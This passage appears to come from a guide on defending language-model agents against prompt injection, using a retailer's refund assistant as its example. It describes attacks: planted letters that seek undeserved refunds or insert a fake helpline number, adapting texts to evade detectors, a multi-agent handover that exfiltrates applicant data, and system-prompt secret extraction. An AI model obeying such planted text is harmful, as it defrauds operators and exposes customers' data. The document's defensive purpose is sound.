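Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure leads staff to identify and stop the attacker with probability q. If these chances stay the same from one attempt to the next, the attacker succeeds before staff stop him with probability

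p / (p + (1 − p)q).

For p = 0.1 and q = 0.5, this is 18 per cent. If a dishonest seller would gain $60 from a refund but lose $500 in withheld payments when staff identify him, he should expect to lose about $400 by trying, even though the screen misses one attack in ten.

The calculation changes if the attacker has little to lose. A customer who can open a new account for free can start again, so the screen only delays him. The calculation changes even more if the attacker can practise elsewhere. Someone who has perfected a letter on a downloaded copy of the detector may have a 90 per cent chance of success on his first live attempt, and the formula then gives 95 per cent.

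Combining different detectors can make it harder to adapt attacks to evade detection. When Munirathinam adapted attack texts to the style-change detector, its detection rate fell from 100 per cent to zero. The library's combined detectors still caught all 20 of these texts, or 14 with the classifier that judges meaning switched off. But Munirathinam had not adapted the texts to the combination, and Nasr and colleagues found that combined detectors did not stop an attacker who had adapted to them.

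An incomplete screen is easiest to justify when attacks are numerous and each one costs little. If each of the retailer's 20 daily attacks would cost $100 if it succeeded, a screen that catches 90 per cent of them reduces the maximum daily loss from $2,000 to $200, which the retailer can accept as a cost of doing business.

Screening is least adequate when a single successful attack would be a disaster. A screen that catches 90 per cent of attacks would miss about 730 of the year's 7,300. If one in a hundred of those could copy the entire customer database, the retailer should expect about seven such thefts a year. Even a screen that caught 99 per cent would leave an average of 0.7 a year, or roughly an even chance of at least one. The assistant should therefore have no access to the whole database, however good the screen is.

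### Lower privileges after reading

David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to those of that person. A stranger who emails a company is not allowed to read the company's files or send mail in its name, so a model that has read the stranger's email should not be able to either.

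At the retailer, a seller may refund a customer from his own balance but not from the retailer's. Once the assistant has read a seller's letter, ordinary software should withdraw the assistant's right to spend the retailer's money. If the prompt contains text from both a seller and a customer, the assistant should keep only the rights that both have. The limit must last as long as the text stays in the prompt, and any note the assistant saves from the letter should carry the same limit into later conversations.

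This protects the retailer even if no detector recognises the attack, as long as the software identifies the writers correctly. But an assistant that opens one web page during a task may lose the rights it needs to finish. The operator can avoid this by reading the page in a separate session and passing on only a checked value, such as a date.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives operators a quick way to find dangerous combinations of rights. The rule applies until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties:

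- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should operate only with human approval or another reliable check, unless it can start a new session with an empty context.

For an injection to steal data, the planted text has to reach the agent, the agent has to reach the data, and the data has to leave. Blocking any one of these steps prevents the theft. For an email assistant, the operator could admit only mail from trusted senders, keep the agent away from the real inbox, or have the owner approve each message before it goes out. An agent's permissions can also change during a session. The agent might start by searching the web without access to private data, then gain access to internal systems after the software has permanently switched off its outside connections.

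The retailer's assistant has all three properties, since it reads strangers' letters, looks up customers' orders and issues refunds. Under the rule, it may not issue refunds on its own.

Meta warns that following the rule is not enough. The rule does not cover less serious results of an injection, such as false information in an answer, so an assistant that satisfies it could still give customers the fake helpline number. The rule also depends on how carefully the operator classifies inputs. The retailer's order records look like internal data but contain delivery notes that customers and sellers wrote.

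### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, proposed by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), puts these limits into the structure of the agent. It builds on Willison's idea of using two models, one that acts and one that reads. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works. Suppose a customer attaches the toaster letter and asks when his replacement will arrive.

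1. A privileged model receives the customer's question and descriptions of the available tools, but not the letter. It writes a plan as a short program that opens the letter, finds the delivery date and shows it to the customer.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes all the tool calls.
3. The interpreter stores the letter as a variable. The privileged model can refer to the variable by name but never receives its contents.
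4. To find the date, the program calls a quarantined model, which has no tools. This model reads the letter and returns a value in the required form, in this case a date.
5. The interpreter attaches a record to every value, called a capability, showing where the value came from and who may read it.
6. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tool, its arguments and their capabilities, and then allows or refuses the call.

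The planted sentence can't add a refund, because the plan was complete before any model read the letter. At worst, it can make the quarantined model return a false date.

A false value can do more harm if an action depends on it. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a plan that looks up Bob's email address in a channel's messages and then writes to him. Someone who posts in the channel could get the quarantined model to return a different address, and the message would go to the wrong person even though the plan was unchanged. The sixth step addresses such cases, since a policy can refuse to send anything to an address that came from an untrusted source.

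CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express a requirement about the whole task, such as that the agent must eventually close every ticket it opens. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore add a stage that checks the complete plan before the agent runs it. If a later step lacks a required approval, the software rejects the plan and returns it to the model for repair. This avoids wasted work, but the check simplifies loops and may reject some safe plans.

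CaMeL's main weakness for the retailer is that it treats the user's request as trusted. That suits a personal assistant, whose owner has no reason to attack it, but the retailer's customers do have one. CaMeL would plan a refund for anyone who asks, so a policy would have to check whether the customer is entitled to it.

The protection can also fail when several agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent coordinated two others, each protected by CaMeL. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The database contained a planted instruction, which the first two agents correctly treated as data. But the coordinating agent then included the database text in its request to the messaging agent, which treats every request as coming from its user. The messaging agent therefore followed the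 instruction and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

In a wider test with five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9 per cent of cases without CaMeL and in 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent. An attacker who targets the handover between agents can still get through, so an operator who saw only the 0.2 per cent might wrongly think the system was safe. Peters-Gill and colleagues reduced the rate to 0.0 per cent by sending instructions and data between agents separately and keeping the record of where each value came from. The retailer needs the same separation for messages from the courier's claims agent.

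These designs make agents less useful. Ma and colleagues tested CaMeL and DRIFT, another defence that restricts an agent's actions, with several models. In nine of the combinations of defence and model, attacks succeeded in at most 6.4 per cent of cases, and the agents completed between 26 and 67 per cent of harmless tasks. An undefended agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 63 per cent, but attacks on it succeeded in 35 to 50 per cent of cases, depending on the method. Part of the range in completed tasks comes from the models themselves, so it does not show how much the defences alone reduce usefulness.

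*ToolFence (2026)* reports that CaMeL was also significantly slower than defences that filter inputs or change the prompt. The loss of usefulness may shrink as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their version lost less usefulness with more capable models, and only a modest amount with the strongest.

### Six design patterns

An operator can often get similar protection from a simpler design if the agent has a narrow job. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to ensure that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any action with harmful consequences.

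| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads their results | In a user's message, make the model pick the wrong action from the list |
| Plan then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads outside material | Change the content of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
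| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted value, such as yes or no | Get its own document misjudged |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another without tools reads outside text | Change the values that the reading model returns |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | Change the values that the program handles |
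| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Influence the search or tool call that the model made from the message |

The patterns differ mainly in how much freedom they leave the agent. An action selector can't answer a question its designers didn't foresee. A planning agent can handle many kinds of request, but it may put a planted value into the wrong place. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining several patterns.

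One of their ten case studies is a furniture retailer's support chatbot that answers questions, cancels orders and files returns. They consider a classifier that rejects questions unrelated to furniture, but note that an attacker can combine a relevant and an irrelevant question in one message. A fixed list of permitted requests is safer, though it turns away honest customers whose requests nobody foresaw. They also propose deleting the customer's message before the model formats the result, so that instructions in the message can't affect the answer.

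The chatbot in the case study reads only the company's own material and is assumed not to look up product reviews. The retailer with the toaster letter can't assume this, because its assistant reads text from sellers and reviewers, so it also needs a pattern that separates reading from acting. The case studies discuss each design's advantages but don't test it, so the retailer would have to measure the effect on its own customers.

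### Human confirmation

Meta's rule and many agent designs require a person to approve the riskiest actions. This works only if the person checks each request properly. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and that users stop reading requests that annoy them.

Suppose the assistant proposes 1,000 refunds a day and two of them result from attacks. An employee who approves everything is right 99.8 per cent of the time, so she will come to see checking as a waste of effort. If she were asked to review only the 50 most unusual refunds, she would have more time for each and a better chance of finding an attack.

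Some attacks are hard to see even for an attentive person. A draft email can hide stolen data in invisible characters, and a programmer may approve a command without understanding what it does. Confirmation by voice is harder still because the user can't look over the message. The software should therefore remove invisible characters, and a refund request should include the order system's reason for waiving the return.

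### Checks on the output

Ordinary code can also check what the assistant is about to send. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested such a filter and other common defences in April 2026. They put three secrets, including a login token, into a chatbot's system prompt. An attacking model sent ten messages per round, received the replies and revised its approach. The attacking model and the chatbot both used Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off.

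The study covered nine configurations. An undefended chatbot revealed everything within 25 rounds. The table shows when seven of the others first leaked nearly everything.

| Defence | Rounds until a nearly complete leak |
|---|---|
| Input screen with phrase rules and a model as judge | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Stated priority of the system prompt over the user | 247 |
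| Security rules at the start and end of the prompt | 277 |
| Output filter | None in 500 |
| All of these defences together | None in 500 |

The output filter blocked any reply that contained a piece of the system prompt. Nothing leaked in three runs of 5,000 attacks each with this filter, or in another three with the full combination. The paper gives a total of 15,000 attacks for the six runs, but six runs of 5,000 add up to 30,000.

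The ninth configuration used every defence in the combination except the output filter. Of 5,000 attacks, 23 leaked something, but none revealed a whole secret. The remaining defences therefore gave considerable protection without the filter.

The zero is weaker evidence for the filter than it seems, because the filter blocked nearly the same things that the scoring counted as leaks. The scoring counted a leak only if the reply contained a secret, the chatbot's name or a run of at least seven words from the system prompt, and the filter blocked replies containing text from that prompt. A paraphrase or an encoded secret could therefore pass the filter and go uncounted. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and the second theorem by Glukhov and colleagues describes gaps of this kind.

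The test also covers only attacks that try to reveal a known text. A filter for secrets would let through an undeserved refund or a fake helpline number. The researchers used single messages instead of longer conversations, and tested the defences on only one model. They report no false alarm rate, although a support assistant often has to quote rules from its system prompt, such as the deadline for returns. Several of them work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

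The study still supports the principle that ordinary code can reliably enforce a rule about exact values. The best protection for a secret is to keep it out of the prompt, as Deep and colleagues also recommend. For other exact values, the retailer can list what it permits. If an answer contains a telephone number or link that is not on the list, the software can block the answer without recognising the attack. A number spelled out in words might escape the check, so it is safest for the software to insert the helpline number itself.

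### The refund function, redesigned

At present, a single model reads all the text, decides whether to give a refund and calls the refund service. The retailer can divide this work as follows.

1. **Identity.** The customer signs in, and the software fixes the account for the session. Order lookups return only that customer's orders, whatever the model requests.
2. **Conversation.** The model that talks to the customer can request an action from a short list, such as a refund, a replacement or a return label. For a refund, it supplies an order number and one of six reasons. It can't set the amount or choose who receives the money.
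3. **Attachments.** A separate model without tools reads each attachment. It returns a form with fixed fields, such as the order number, the delivery date and the type of damage, and no free text.
4. **Decision.** Ordinary code checks that the order belongs to the account and that nobody has refunded it already. It takes the price from the order system and pays only to the original card. It also requires a courier's scan of the returned item, or a waiver that the seller or staff have recorded in the order system.
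5. **Confirmation.** The customer approves a summary that the software has written from the order record.
6. **Review.** Cases that fail a check for lack of evidence go to staff, who can read the original attachment next to the order record.
7. **Limits.** For cheap broken items, the code may waive the return automatically, but only for items under $30 and up to a total of $1,000 a day. After that, staff decide.

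The conversation model still handles untrusted text and private data, but it can no longer make payments. The refund service makes them instead, and it contains no language model for an attacker to manipulate.

The toaster letter now fails even if the detector misses it. The reading model has no field for reporting a waiver, and the refund service finds no waiver in the order system. The seller could record one himself, but the retailer can then charge the refund to his balance, so he gains nothing. The customer with the leaking kettle gets her money without delay because her seller has recorded a waiver that lets buyers keep the faulty kettles.

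Some honest customers will wait longer. If staff review 150 of 1,000 refund requests a day and spend three minutes on each, the reviews take seven and a half hours a day. Customers also wait when a seller makes a genuine offer by letter but forgets to record it. The retailer should compare the share of honest requests that the old and new designs complete without help. If many people get stuck at the same point, it should add a reason or a field to the forms.

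The limit caps the loss from automatic waivers at $1,000 a day, whatever the screen misses. An attacker could use up the limit each morning, and honest customers with broken mugs would then have to wait for staff. The code can reduce this problem by allowing each account only one automatic waiver every three months.

The retailer keeps the input screen in front of these controls, but the screen no longer has to prevent every fraudulent refund. The retailer can therefore raise the threshold for typed messages and turn away fewer honest customers. Screening attachments still helps staff find dishonest sellers. A planted letter can still give the assistant a false delivery date, so the assistant should take dates from the courier's records whenever they exist.
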